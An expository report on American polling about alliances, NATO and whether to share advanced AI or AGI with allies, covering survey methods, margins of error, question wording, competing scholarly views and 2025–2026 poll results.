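# American Public Opinion on Alliances and on Sharing Advanced Technology with Allies

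## What a stake in AGI could mean and how the polls are made

Treaties commit the United States to help defend dozens of other countries. Many belong to NATO, the military alliance between the United States, Canada and much of Europe. Others, such as Japan, South Korea and Australia, have separate agreements with the United States. Pollsters have asked Americans about these commitments for half a century. They have asked much less about whether the country should share its most advanced technology with its allies, and very little about artificial general intelligence.

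Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some writers define it more narrowly. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, reserves the term for systems that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. Pollsters usually ask about "AI" without specifying what kind, so one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a drone. Readers can only infer views on AGI from such polls.

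"Ally" also has more than one meaning. Strictly, it means a country that the United States has promised by treaty to defend, and this report uses it that way unless a poll or proposal names other countries. The public uses the word more loosely. In the Reagan Foundation's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025), 75 percent of Americans called Ukraine an ally and 74 percent said the same of Japan, though of the two only Japan has a defense treaty with the United States. Proposals also differ on which countries count as allies, and Taiwan is the awkward case.

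A stake is any of four things that Washington might offer an ally: access to AI systems, a part in developing them, a share of the gains, or a vote or veto over decisions. Much of the discussion about allied cooperation on AI involves none of these. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). OpenAI made a similar appeal in September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). A country could join either coalition and help write the standards without having any claim on the technology.

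### Four kinds of stake

Access commits the United States least, because it can usually withdraw it, so an ally that has only access depends on Washington's current policy. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models after a report that users could get around the safeguards on one of them. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, but Anthropic restored the stronger model only to US-based organizations with federal approval, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing *The Telegraph*, reports that in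 October the White House also reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

How much an owner gives away by sharing an AI model depends on the form of access. With an API, the ally sends requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers, and the owner can cut the connection. If the ally holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can run the model itself, and nobody can reliably recall a copy. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers both forms of access for a joint project between the United States, its allies and the big AI companies. The weights would go only to licensed bodies in each country, under monitoring.

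Joint development goes further, with allies contributing money, chips, energy or scientists and gaining knowledge that Washington can't take back. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads and whose costs it shares with partners such as Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. The program sorts partners into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, what subcontracts they can bid for and how soon they get the aircraft. In Belfield's AI version, the computing clusters would be in the United States and American agencies would run their security. Forethought would put half of the data centers in other founding countries.

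A share of the gains means money or products worth money. Forethought proposes a company-like body in which members buy equity and receive profits in proportion to their holdings. It would also set aside 10 percent of the equity to be shared among all countries in good standing, including non-members, with half divided equally and half by population. To stay in good standing, a country would mainly have to refrain from training its own frontier models without permission, so its share of the gains would also be a payment for that restraint.

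The last thing a stake could mean is a vote or a veto, and the two proposals differ most on this. Belfield considers the obvious voting schemes (consensus, one vote per state, votes weighted by contribution) and finds that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield thinks it more likely that Washington would decide after notifying or consulting the other states, which could complain and could always leave. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* would give other states real votes. Its model is the international satellite organization that grew out of an American push in the early 1960s for a global communications system. The paper connects that push with the space race and the contest with the Soviet Union for "hearts and minds".

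Under the Intelsat-style plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and the other founders 15 percent together. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan, which Belfield includes among the allies, could join only later, a concession meant to make Chinese membership more likely. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Neither the United States nor the other members could reach two-thirds of the votes alone, so each side could block the other.

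Forethought also proposes physical guarantees in case the US government tries to seize the project once AGI exists. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. An administration would have to defend to the American public an agreement that assumes it might break its word. Forethought chose the 52 percent for political feasibility, and it holds that the project must both be and appear to be in America's interest. But it describes the plan as work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and the plan is included here as an example of what a full stake might contain.

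The four are ranked roughly by how much control an administration would have to tell voters it had given up. Their value may not follow the same order. Know-how from joint development could matter more to an ally, and be a greater loss to the United States, than a modest dividend, and a seat on a board that Washington always controls may be worth less than a copy of the weights.

### Who does the polling

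Most of the evidence on what those voters think comes from a handful of organizations. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy research group, has the longest record, having surveyed Americans on world affairs since 1974. Its recent surveys use a probability-based panel, a standing group of people recruited at random who agree to answer surveys regularly. The Pew Research Center also uses such a panel, the American Trends Panel, which it recruits by inviting people who live at randomly chosen addresses. Gallup recruits its own panel through random telephone numbers and addresses.

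People volunteer for YouGov's panel, and YouGov picks and weights respondents so that the sample resembles the country. This method is cheap and fast and often works well, but it relies on volunteers resembling non-volunteers of the same age, education and politics. For its November 2025 survey, the Reagan Institute, part of the foundation named after the former president, reached 984 people by telephone and another 1,523 through an online panel. Most questions went to only half of the respondents.

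A poll that recruits people at random can still be skewed if many of them decline to take part. The February 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center (2026), a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, had a combined response rate of 6.6 percent. About 25 percent of the households the center approached for its panel joined, and about 26 percent of the members it invited to this survey finished it. The center also removed 93 interviews from people who rushed, skipped half the questions or gave the same answer to every item in a grid. Weighting can correct for too few young people or Trump voters, but it can't do much if the people who answer surveys are also more interested in politics than their neighbors, which could well matter on a subject as remote as alliance policy for AGI.

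Pew measured opinion of NATO by telephone until March 2020, when it moved the question to its online panel, according to a note in Wike (2026), in *American Public Opinion on Foreign Policy*. People answer online surveys a little differently than they answer an interviewer, so part of any change in the trend across that date may come from the switch.

### What a margin of error covers

AP-NORC's February poll interviewed 1,133 adults, of whom 378 were Republicans or leaned that way. For a simple random sample, the textbook 95 percent margin of error at its widest, when opinion splits evenly, is

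1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 378) ≈ 0.050,

or plus or minus 5.0 percentage points. AP-NORC states 6.4.

The gap comes from weighting and other features of the sample design. If a poll has too few Republicans without a college degree, the pollster counts each one it has more heavily, so the result depends more on a few people's answers. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. The margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so the design effect here is (6.4 ÷ 5.0)², or about 1.6. The 378 Republicans give about the same precision as 235 would in a simple random sample. For the poll's 541 Democrats, the stated margin is 6.1 points and the implied design effect is about 2.1, so their results are only slightly more precise than the Republicans', despite the larger sample.

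Small shifts in partisan opinion are hard to detect with polls of this size. The margin of error for a change between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. If each poll has a 6.4-point margin among Republicans, the margin for the change is about 9 points, so a five-point drop since last year in Republicans' support for an ally may be only sampling error. The partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on the same question, has a margin of nearly 9 points within this one poll, and a change in that gap between two such polls has a margin of more than 12.

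Large changes in opinion exceed the margin of error. In AP-NORC polls, the share of all adults who said NATO membership is good for the United States rose 13 points, from 57 percent in March 2025 to 70 percent in February 2026, and the margin of error on that change is roughly 6 points. Several polls that show a change in the same direction can also be strong enough evidence of a shift when no single poll is.

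Pollsters calculate the margin of error differently. AP-NORC includes the design effect. The Reagan Institute's stated margins, 2 points for the full sample of 2,507 and 2.8 for half of it, match the simple formula, which doesn't account for weighting, so they are probably too small. Its report on the November 2025 survey shows opposition to leaving NATO down 3 points since June among Democrats and up 4 among Republicans who don't identify with Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. Neither change is strong evidence that opinion shifted. Opt-in panels aren't random samples, so the formula doesn't apply to them, and any margin depends on the pollster's statistical model being right.

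### Wording, and opinions that people do not have yet

Sampling error is at least calculable. The wording of a question can move a result further, and no formula warns the reader.

A headline based on either the Reagan survey or the AP-NORC poll could mislead, because the two offered different answers. In the Reagan survey, 84 percent of Americans called Canada an ally. Three months later, only 49 percent told AP-NORC that Canada and the United States were "close allies". The Reagan figure combines people who chose a strong ally with those who chose "something of an ally", while AP-NORC offered "friendly but not close allies" as a separate answer, which another 30 percent chose. The polls nearly agree when AP-NORC's top two answers are added together. Canada then gets 79 percent, Japan gets 71 percent against 74 in the Reagan survey, and Britain gets 87 against 86.

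Offering a middle option also affects the results. When the Reagan Institute asked for a favorable or unfavorable view of NATO, 22 percent chose unfavorable. AP-NORC let people answer that membership was neither good nor bad for the country, and 20 percent did, while only 9 percent called it bad. The questions differ in other ways, but many mild critics probably choose the middle option when there is one. The order of the answers matters too, because some people favor whichever they read first or heard last, so AP-NORC reverses the list for half of its sample.

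Some poll questions give respondents a reason to favor one answer. The Reagan Institute asked whether the United States should withdraw from NATO, and 59 percent were opposed. When it asked again after telling people that NATO members had promised to raise defense spending from 2 to 5 percent of GDP by 2030, opposition rose to 65 percent. The second figure shows how people respond to one favorable fact without the counterarguments they would hear in a campaign. A cleaner method is the survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different wordings or facts. A conjoint experiment is a type that varies several terms of an offer at once.

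Changing a few words in a question can shift people's answers partly because many of them had no firm view to begin with. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that much of the opinion that surveys record is made up on the spot, by people who would answer differently next month. The question sounds reasonable and answering feels more polite than shrugging, so, without meaning to lie, they go with whatever comes to mind, such as a party, a recent headline or the tone of the question. When George Bishop and colleagues later asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, around a third offered an opinion.

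Polls can identify people without a settled opinion by offering them an answer that says so. On AP-NORC's question about NATO, an alliance more than 75 years old, 1 percent said they didn't know. When the Reagan Institute asked whether more AI in military systems was a good idea, a bad idea or "too soon to say", 47 percent chose "too soon to say", 27 percent a good idea and 24 percent a bad one. In versions that mentioned either human oversight or an advantage over China, "good idea" rose to 38 or 39 percent, and "too soon to say" fell by most of that amount. People answering Gallup's question about developing AI with allies are about as undecided. A poll question about giving Japan or Germany a vote on when to deploy AGI would cover something most people have never had any reason to consider.

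## Three views of how much the public would accept

Scholars and pollsters disagree about how much freedom public opinion leaves a president in foreign policy, and three of their positions bear on an offer to share AGI with allies. On the wide-room view, public support for allies is stable enough that an administration could offer them a real stake. On the narrow-room view, that support is easy to express but conditional, and people would withdraw it if the offer gave away control or gains. On the leader-driven view, most people have no settled opinion and would follow their party's leaders. These scholars and pollsters were writing about NATO, trade and war, not AGI, so the premises below are theirs, but the predictions about a stake in AGI are inferences.

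### The wide-room view

The first argument for this view is that public support for consulting allies is decades old. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans in 1974, 2020 and 2025 whether the United States should mainly consult its major allies before making major foreign policy decisions or mainly decide on its own. The share choosing consultation rose from 51 percent to 56 and then 60, and in 2025, 21 percent wanted it to decide alone. The Council concludes that if American policy is undercutting the alliances, public discontent isn't the cause.

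In *The American Political Environment Is Ripe for a New Foreign Policy Vision*, Tama argues that support for alliances has also survived a decade of attacks from Donald Trump, who for much of that time had a president's power to command attention. Large majorities in both parties still think the alliances benefit the United States. Trump did move Republicans to the right on immigration, so voters were listening to him, but he didn't persuade them about allies. In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, a member of the survey's advisory committee goes further, arguing that Americans have grown fonder of the approach Trump is trying to overturn.

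People can easily tell a pollster they like allies without having thought much about it, so the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, has respondents study an issue before giving their opinion. In an August 2024 survey described in Voice of the People's *International Engagement*, people read a briefing on NATO and its promise of mutual defense, then judged arguments for and against U.S. membership. A little over half found the arguments against it convincing. Even so, 78 percent wanted to stay in NATO, including 70 percent of Republicans. In 2019, Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy had people meet in person to discuss the promise to defend NATO members, and support for reaffirming it rose from 72 to 83 percent.

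If opinion generally behaves this way, an administration needn't fear a public debate about sharing AGI. The analogy is loose, though, because the NATO briefing could include the fact that allies joined the American operation in Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks, and there is no comparable example for shared AI.

The last premise is that leaders underestimate how much the public would accept. Steven Kull, who founded the Maryland program, and I. M. Destler argued in *Misreading the Public* (1999) that officials, legislators and journalists believed Americans wanted to withdraw from the world when polls showed that most did not. A president who shares that belief might never make an offer that voters would accept.

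Hoff, in *Americans are not giving up on NATO*, defends a more conditional version of this view on behalf of the Reagan Institute. In the institute's survey before the 2026 NATO summit, 69 percent of MAGA Republicans, those who identify with Trump's movement, said they would back a military response to an attack on a NATO ally, yet 63 percent of them wanted to leave NATO. Hoff calls this a paradox and suggests that skeptics judge the alliance by its performance, particularly what Europeans spend on defense. The public may therefore accept a great deal, but only for allies that spend enough on defense.

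For AGI, the wide-room view implies that comfortable majorities would support giving allies access and developing systems with them. Most people should also support giving allies a share of the gains, at least if the allies have contributed money or chips. Support should be lowest, though still substantial, for giving allies a vote or veto, because people who want the United States to consult its allies haven't said that they want it bound by what the allies decide. It would count against this view if people who value the alliances turned against giving allies a stake as soon as they learned what the United States would have to give up, and it would count more strongly if they did so after hearing both sides.

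### The narrow-room view

In *The Retreat of the West* (2020), Peter Trubowitz and Brian Burgoon start with governments and parties rather than polls. They separate two things that people usually lump together as internationalism. "Power" is investment in the military and the common defense, measured by defense spending as a share of GDP. "Partnership" is a commitment to open economies, institutionalized cooperation and multilateral governance, measured by indices of trade and capital controls, treaties and membership in international organizations. Across 30 industrialized democracies, governments tended to invest in both during the Cold War. Their commitment to power began to weaken shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed. Partnership grew until the early 2000s, then slowed and in many cases declined. Over the same decades, mainstream parties lost votes to the radical left and right.

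Trubowitz and Burgoon use the term "nationalists" for voters who want a strong military and are willing to use it, but resist anything that dilutes sovereignty. Such a voter could sincerely tell a pollster that the United States should defend Japan and still be appalled at Japan voting on what an American AI may do. Polls about defending allies would then be weak evidence of support for giving allies the more ambitious kinds of stake, such as a vote.

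These data are limited evidence of what Americans think, because they track what governments did and what parties promised. The Chicago Council's polls point the other way. But an administration has to get its policy past politicians as well as voters, and Kupchan and Trubowitz (2021) argue in *The Home Front* that the political foundations of American internationalism have collapsed.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Anti-Globalization Backlash, With Peter Trubowitz* gives Trubowitz's explanation for the decline. During the Cold War, fear of the Soviet Union made parties at the extremes look dangerous and gave Western governments a reason to show workers that capitalism would look after them. Both pressures eased when the Cold War ended. Trubowitz and Burgoon write in their later book, *Geopolitics and democracy*, that governments then globalized markets and pooled sovereignty while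 cutting social protection. Voters who had lost out began to ask how they benefited. They also resented what Trubowitz calls sovereignty costs, "the loss or the sense of losing control to international institutions".

Trubowitz grants that this resentment doesn't move a majority, but a minority can block a treaty because approval requires two-thirds of the Senate. Kupchan and Trubowitz (2025) point out in *A Middle Way for American Foreign Policy* that the Senate gives extra influence to less populous, rural states, where skepticism of open trade and immigration is higher. If a plan sent part of the profits from AGI abroad while Americans feared for their own jobs, they would ask "what's in it for me" about as sharply as they would of any plan.

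NATO has invoked its mutual defense clause once, on behalf of the United States, so most Americans have never had to make a sacrifice for an ally that they could trace to the treaty. Even the Maryland program's well-briefed respondents become less generous when costs come up. Asked what to do about low European defense spending, about half chose to stay in NATO but cut American military spending in Europe to match, according to Voice of the People. Only 12 percent would have threatened to leave. These answers suggest that respondents value the alliance but want to spend less on it. One 71-year-old man in the Chicago Council's 2025 survey described himself as "sick of being suckered paying for freeloader countries".

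Government officials are the most open about wanting to keep AI in American hands. A Trump administration official defended the refusal to exempt Britain from the June ban on Anthropic's models, calling an exemption "completely illogical" because the ban was meant to protect American technology. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026) relays the remark from the *New York Post*. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, until the United States had tested them. An official told *Politico* that this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

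The official's stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, which is a reason to delay sharing but not to refuse it permanently. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios article, describes the restrictions as part of a transactional approach that treats allies as trusted partners only in some cases. None of this is evidence about voters, but an opponent of sharing AGI could easily argue to them that "we built it, so we should control it."

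Kupchan and Trubowitz's view leaves some room for giving allies access to AI, especially if Washington can withdraw the access and gets something in return. They also see little public appetite for Trump's unilateralism, and they would offer allies preferential access to American research and development programs as one inducement to spend more on defense. On this view, the public might accept joint development if allies contributed money and the work stayed in the United States, but would see a share of the gains as a giveaway and an allied veto as a direct loss of sovereignty. If a majority, including many Republicans, still supported an offer after reading that allies could block American decisions and keep part of the profits, it would be hard to maintain that support for allies fails when control is at stake.

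### The leader-driven view

Both views assume that the public has an opinion to discover. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) took up Converse's doubts about that assumption and explained where people's improvised answers to polls come from. The more closely people follow politics, the more political messages they receive. They tend to reject the messages they recognize as coming from the other side and accept the rest, and they draw on what they have accepted when they answer pollsters.

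The pattern of opinion should therefore depend on what leaders are saying. If both parties' leaders back a policy, the people who follow politics most closely should support it most, whichever party they belong to. If the leaders disagree, the opinions of attentive Democrats and Republicans should diverge, while those of people who pay no attention should hardly change. Adam Berinsky, who studied American opinion during wars, added that people don't need to hear from their own party's leaders to form an opinion. For example, a Democrat can decide what to think of a policy just from knowing that it is Trump's.

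Justin Logan and Trevor Thrall applied this theory to the Chicago Council's findings in *Make America Safe Again* (The National Interest, 2019). The Council had reported record support for NATO, alliances and trade. Logan and Thrall attributed it to dislike of Trump and to habit, after decades in which leaders of both parties agreed. They cite, among other evidence, the share of Democrats who saw Russian military power as a critical threat, which rose from 38 percent in 2016 to 65 percent in 2018, when Democrats saw Trump as friendly toward Russia. If they are right, Trump's criticism of alliances increased public support for them, and some of that support could disappear once he is gone or a Democratic president is responsible for the policy.

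That reply to Tama works well for Democrats but explains less about Republicans, who had good reason to follow Trump. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (2026), the share of Republicans who see benefits in the European alliance fell to about half in 2023, under Joe Biden, and was back to a majority in 2025, under Trump. Perhaps Republicans trust an alliance more when their own president is managing it, but they can't simply have been repeating what Trump said about allies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans back NATO; Republicans split along Trump-party lines* gives more support to the idea that Republicans follow Trump. It finds that those who mainly support Trump differ on NATO from those who mainly support the party. But people who already disliked NATO could have been drawn to Trump.

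Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist at Columbia University, reaches a related conclusion but has a higher opinion of the public. In a talk at the Brookings Institution, *The Insiders' Game* (2024), Saunders argued that voters can form sensible opinions about foreign policy when they have the information, but that they are busy with their own lives and leave the subject to elites. They rarely vote on it, and they rely on those elites to pull the "fire alarm" if something goes badly wrong. Presidents therefore bargain first with insiders, who include presidential advisers, legislators and military officials, according to New Books Network's summary of Saunders's book. These insiders can punish a president long before the next election, and a president can win them over with concessions or promotions.

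Saunders writes about the use of force and does not apply the argument to AGI. If the argument also holds for AGI, an administration's main problem would be to keep a few dozen people from raising the alarm. An endorsement from someone known for guarding American power would help. Saunders gives the example of a president who wants to stay out of a war and would like John Bolton, a well-known hawk, to call the war a bad idea. A Democratic president would probably find such an endorsement harder to get, because Democrats have to worry about looking weak in a way that Republicans do not.

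The leader-driven view gives no fixed ranking of the four stakes. Even a veto for allies might get a majority if both parties' leaders backed it. If one party's leaders attacked the plan, their voters could turn against even bare access. The terms would matter mostly as arguments for leaders to use, though Logan and Thrall accept that leaders can't sell a policy forever once it is visibly failing. To refute the view, a researcher would have to find people who give the same answer about sharing AGI when asked again months later, or who keep their answer after their own party's leader takes the other side.

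### Where the views part

The three views can each be right about part of the matter. The public might be generous about access, stingy about vetoes and open to persuasion on everything in between. Six questions separate them:

1. How firm is support for allies, and what do Americans expect in return? Hoff's paying allies and the narrow-room view's freeloaders could turn out to be the same complaint at different strengths.
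2. How far is the support partisan? A president can't build a lasting commitment on one party if the other would cancel it.
3. Does it extend to technology? People may be willing to send troops to defend a country without being willing to give it the designs of their best weapons.
4. Does the wish to lead in AI override it? Some voters might see allies as help in staying ahead of China, and others as more competitors.
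5. Can leaders move opinion on the subject? If they can, today's polls are a poor guide to what the public would accept after a campaign.
6. Do the terms of the offer matter? Wide-room and narrow-room writers both need the answer to be yes, since they expect people to distinguish access from a veto. On the leader-driven view, it matters more who makes the offer.

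## How strongly Americans support alliances and what they expect in return

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) surveyed 2,148 American adults between July 18 and 30, 2025. Fifty-five percent called maintaining alliances a "very effective" way to achieve the country's foreign policy goals, up 9 points from 2024 and equal to the previous high from January 2020. Forty-eight percent said the same of superior military power.

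The share of Americans who call alliances "very effective" varies a good deal and was only 32 percent in 2015. The combined share who call them "very" or "somewhat effective" has been much steadier, staying between 84 and 93 percent since 2014.

In the same survey, record shares said that alliances benefit the United States, either alone or together with its allies. The figures were 68 percent for alliances in Europe, 72 percent for East Asia and 67 percent for the Middle East. When the Chicago Council asked about alliances in general in June 2026, 55 percent said both sides benefit, 15 percent said only the United States does, 19 percent said only the allies do, and 10 percent said neither does. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *What Americans Think of the U.S.-South Korea Alliance Before the Midterms* (2026) reports a slightly higher total who see a benefit to the United States,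 75 percent, from a YouGov survey of 1,207 adults in late August.

These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to offer allies more, but people don't have to support alliances strongly to see a benefit in them. Most of these respondents think the United States itself benefits. The figures don't show what they would think of an alliance in which it gave up more than it got.

### NATO, and whether support fell in 2026

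The Council asks what the United States should do about its commitment to NATO. In a poll of 1,038 adults on June 5–8, 2026, 25 percent wanted to increase it and 43 percent to maintain it, for a total of 68 percent. The total was 73 percent in May 2025 and peaked at 81 percent in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Before 2026, it was last below 72 percent in 1998. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.1 points, so if the 2025 poll was about the same size, the margin on the change is about 4.4 points. The five-point drop is only slightly larger than that, but it is probably real. All of the drop was in the share who would maintain the commitment, since the share who would increase it was 25 percent in both polls.

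The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) includes a simpler question, whether people view NATO favorably or unfavorably. From 2018 to June 2025, between 59 and 62 percent viewed it favorably. In November 2025 the figure rose to 68 percent, which the Reagan Institute (2025) announced as the highest ever. By early June 2026 it had fallen to 63 percent, according to the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026).

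The share with a "very favorable" view of NATO hardly changed over that year, going from 33 percent to 33 to 34. The "somewhat favorable" share rose from 29 percent to 36, then fell back to 29. The pollsters interviewed different people each time, so the results can't show who changed their mind, but about a third of the country seems to like NATO a lot regardless of the news, and the changes that make headlines seem to come from a smaller group with milder opinions. Support for defending a NATO ally with military force also rose and then fell, from 71 percent to 76 to 72. Support for leaving NATO rose slightly, from 33 percent to 34 to 37.

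Polls taken at the same time also show different levels of support. In the last days of May 2026, YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026) found that 53 percent of Americans viewed NATO favorably, ten points below the Reagan Institute's result from nearly the same week. But the unfavorable shares were almost identical, at 25 and 26 percent. The polls differed in how many people said they didn't know, which was 23 percent of YouGov's sample and 11 percent of the Reagan Institute's. Among those who gave an opinion, 68 percent were favorable in YouGov's poll and 71 percent in the Reagan Institute's. So about a quarter of Americans dislike NATO, and the size of the majority that likes it depends partly on how easy the pollster makes it to answer "don't know."

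The newest results, from a Reagan Institute poll, are the gloomiest. The institute interviewed 2,508 adults on November 4–12, 2026, just after midterm elections in which Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). The institute's own summary, *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), describes "a dour mood" and says that ratings of allies "declined across the board". The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy* gives the figures for six countries, which the table below compares with those from a year earlier. The last column shows the share who called each country a "close ally" in the AP-NORC Center's February 2026 poll.

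| Country | Ally, Nov. 2025 (%) | Ally, Nov. 2026 (%) | Close ally, Feb. 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 86 | 78 | 56 |
| Canada | 84 | 73 | 49 |
| Ukraine | 75 | 65 | 21 |
| Japan | 74 | 67 | 36 |
| Poland | 74 | 66 | not asked |
| Israel | 66 | 58 | 54 |

The drops range from 7 to 11 points, all larger than the estimated margin of error. About 1,250 people rated each country in 2025. If as many did so in 2026, the margin of error on the change would be about 4 points before weighting, and between 5 and 6 with weighting as heavy as AP-NORC's. For all of these countries except Ukraine, the new figure is also the lowest in the series.

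It is less clear that people were judging the allies themselves. Britain, Poland and Israel have very different relations with Washington, yet each fell by 8 points. Over the same year, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in their own military fell from 49 to 41 percent, and approval of the military action against Iran fell from 54 percent in June to 45 percent in November. People who are tired of a war may be rating everything connected with foreign policy lower. There was already some sign of this in the Reagan Institute's June 2026 survey, in which 57 percent said American involvement in international events mostly benefits the United States, down from 66 percent a year before, although the figure was also 57 percent in May 2024.

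Trends since 2018 make the decline in ally ratings look longer than it was. RealClearPolling's *Hegseth Plan To Refocus Army Near Home Popular, Appetite for Intervention Persists* reports that by November 2025, Ukraine was the only one of 15 countries whose ally rating had risen since the Reagan Institute began asking. Japan's had fallen from 86 to 74 percent. But 10 of those 12 points were lost between October 2019 and February 2021, when "don't know" rose from 3 to 14 percent and the share calling Japan an enemy didn't rise. "Don't know" also jumped for Britain and Taiwan, which looks more like a change in how the pollsters collected answers than Americans cooling on all three countries at once. Some of the later cooling is real, since the share calling Japan an enemy rose from 14 percent in early 2021 to 19 percent in late 2025.

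In date order, the polls fit together fairly well: opinion of allies was low in the spring of 2025, improved until the winter and then fell during 2026. In AP-NORC's polls, the share who thought NATO membership was good for the United States rose 13 points in less than a year, and by February 2026 it was higher than in April 2022. Over the same months, the share calling Germany a close ally rose from 27 to 36 percent, and the share calling Israel one rose from 40 to 54 percent. These results seem to contradict a decline, but AP-NORC finished interviewing on February 23, days before the American campaign against Iran began.

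Other polls taken after the war began are mixed. A Pew survey reported in April found record disapproval of NATO (*NATO Disapproval Hits Record High in New Survey as Alliance Shows Cracks*, 2026). In July, Rasmussen Reports' *NATO* found that 62 percent of voters still viewed the alliance favorably. The Korea Economic Institute of America described views of alliances as steady in late summer.

American support for allies declined only to a limited extent. Americans became noticeably cooler toward particular countries and slightly cooler toward NATO, though on the Reagan Institute's measure, opinion of NATO only returned to its mid-2025 level. The belief that alliances benefit the United States had not fallen by September, and in November a majority still supported defending a NATO ally under attack. An administration that made an offer to allies in early 2027 would face a public less favorable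 toward them than a year earlier, though most people would still support them.

### Which countries people have in mind

The share of Americans who consider a country a close ally can fall quickly, as it did for Canada. In AP-NORC polls, 62 percent said Canada and the United States were close allies in September 2023, and 45 percent said so in March 2025, after Donald Trump had begun talking about making Canada the 51st state. The share was 49 percent in February 2026, a rise within the margin of error. Few people called Canada an enemy (2 percent in 2023 and 3 percent in 2026). More chose "not friendly but not enemies", which rose from 9 percent in 2023 to 19 percent in 2025 and was 16 percent in 2026.

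AP-NORC asks people to describe the relationship between the United States and Canada. Someone who likes Canada and is appalled by the president's treatment of it could accurately answer that the two countries are no longer close. Part of the drop therefore reflects news about the relationship rather than a change in how Americans feel about Canada. The Reagan Institute asks whether people see a country as an ally or an enemy, and that question has the same problem to a lesser degree.

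The two pollsters' results also rank countries differently. In late 2025, 75 percent of people called Ukraine an ally and 66 percent called Israel one. Yet only 21 percent told AP-NORC that Ukraine was a *close* ally, while 54 percent said so of Israel. Neither country has a defense treaty with the United States, unlike Japan, which 36 percent called a close ally. Many Americans seem to see Ukraine as a country on their side and Israel as a partner, though a divisive one. By November 2026, 32 percent called Israel an enemy.

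Americans rated South Korea lowest of the treaty allies that AP-NORC asked about. Thirty-one percent called it a close ally and 32 percent called it friendly but not close. Thirteen percent called it an enemy, compared with 3 percent for Japan and 2 percent for Germany. Some of that 13 percent may have been thinking of North Korea, because the half of the sample that rated South Korea wasn't asked about the North.

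Americans express much more support for South Korea when a question mentions the alliance or North Korea. In the Korea Economic Institute's survey, 68 percent had a favorable view of South Korea, about the same as in 2020. Sixty-four percent thought the alliance served American national security, and 71 percent said they would use American troops to defend South Korea if North Korea invaded. More than twice as many Americans say they would go to war for South Korea as call it a close ally, so that label is a poor guide to what people would do for a country.

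How Americans view individual allies may still matter for AGI, because opponents of sharing could choose which ally to talk about. Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-style project would give founding votes to eight countries besides the United States. AP-NORC asked about five of them (Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea), and Britain was the only one that more than half of Americans considered a close ally. A treaty would raise the question of giving a say to specific countries, and it is harder to win support for giving one to Germany and South Korea than to "our allies" in general.

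### Help in return for help

The same 71-year-old who complained to the Chicago Council about freeloaders said, "We have commitments to our allies as long as they reciprocate." Plenty of Americans probably agree, but it is harder to establish whether this belief determines their support for alliances. YouGov ran an experiment on this question in March 2026.

It relied on an old finding that the order of questions can change people's answers. In 1948 the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries. Only a little over a third said yes. When the pollsters first asked whether Communist countries should let in American reporters, nearly three-quarters said the United States should let in Communist ones. People who had claimed the right for their own side felt they had to grant it to the other.

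YouGov's *Alliances Experiment* (2026) used the same design with 1,098 adult citizens from its opt-in panel. A random half first answered whether allies should agree to help if the United States asked, then whether the United States should agree to help if its allies asked. The other half answered the same questions in reverse order. If Americans think of alliances as an exchange, those who have just said that allies should help the United States ought to be more willing to help allies in return.

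Respondents were slightly more likely to say the United States should help its allies if they had first been asked whether allies should help the United States (57 percent, against 51 percent of those asked about helping allies first). The order made almost no difference to whether they said allies should help the United States, with 54 percent saying so when asked this second and 52 percent when asked it first.

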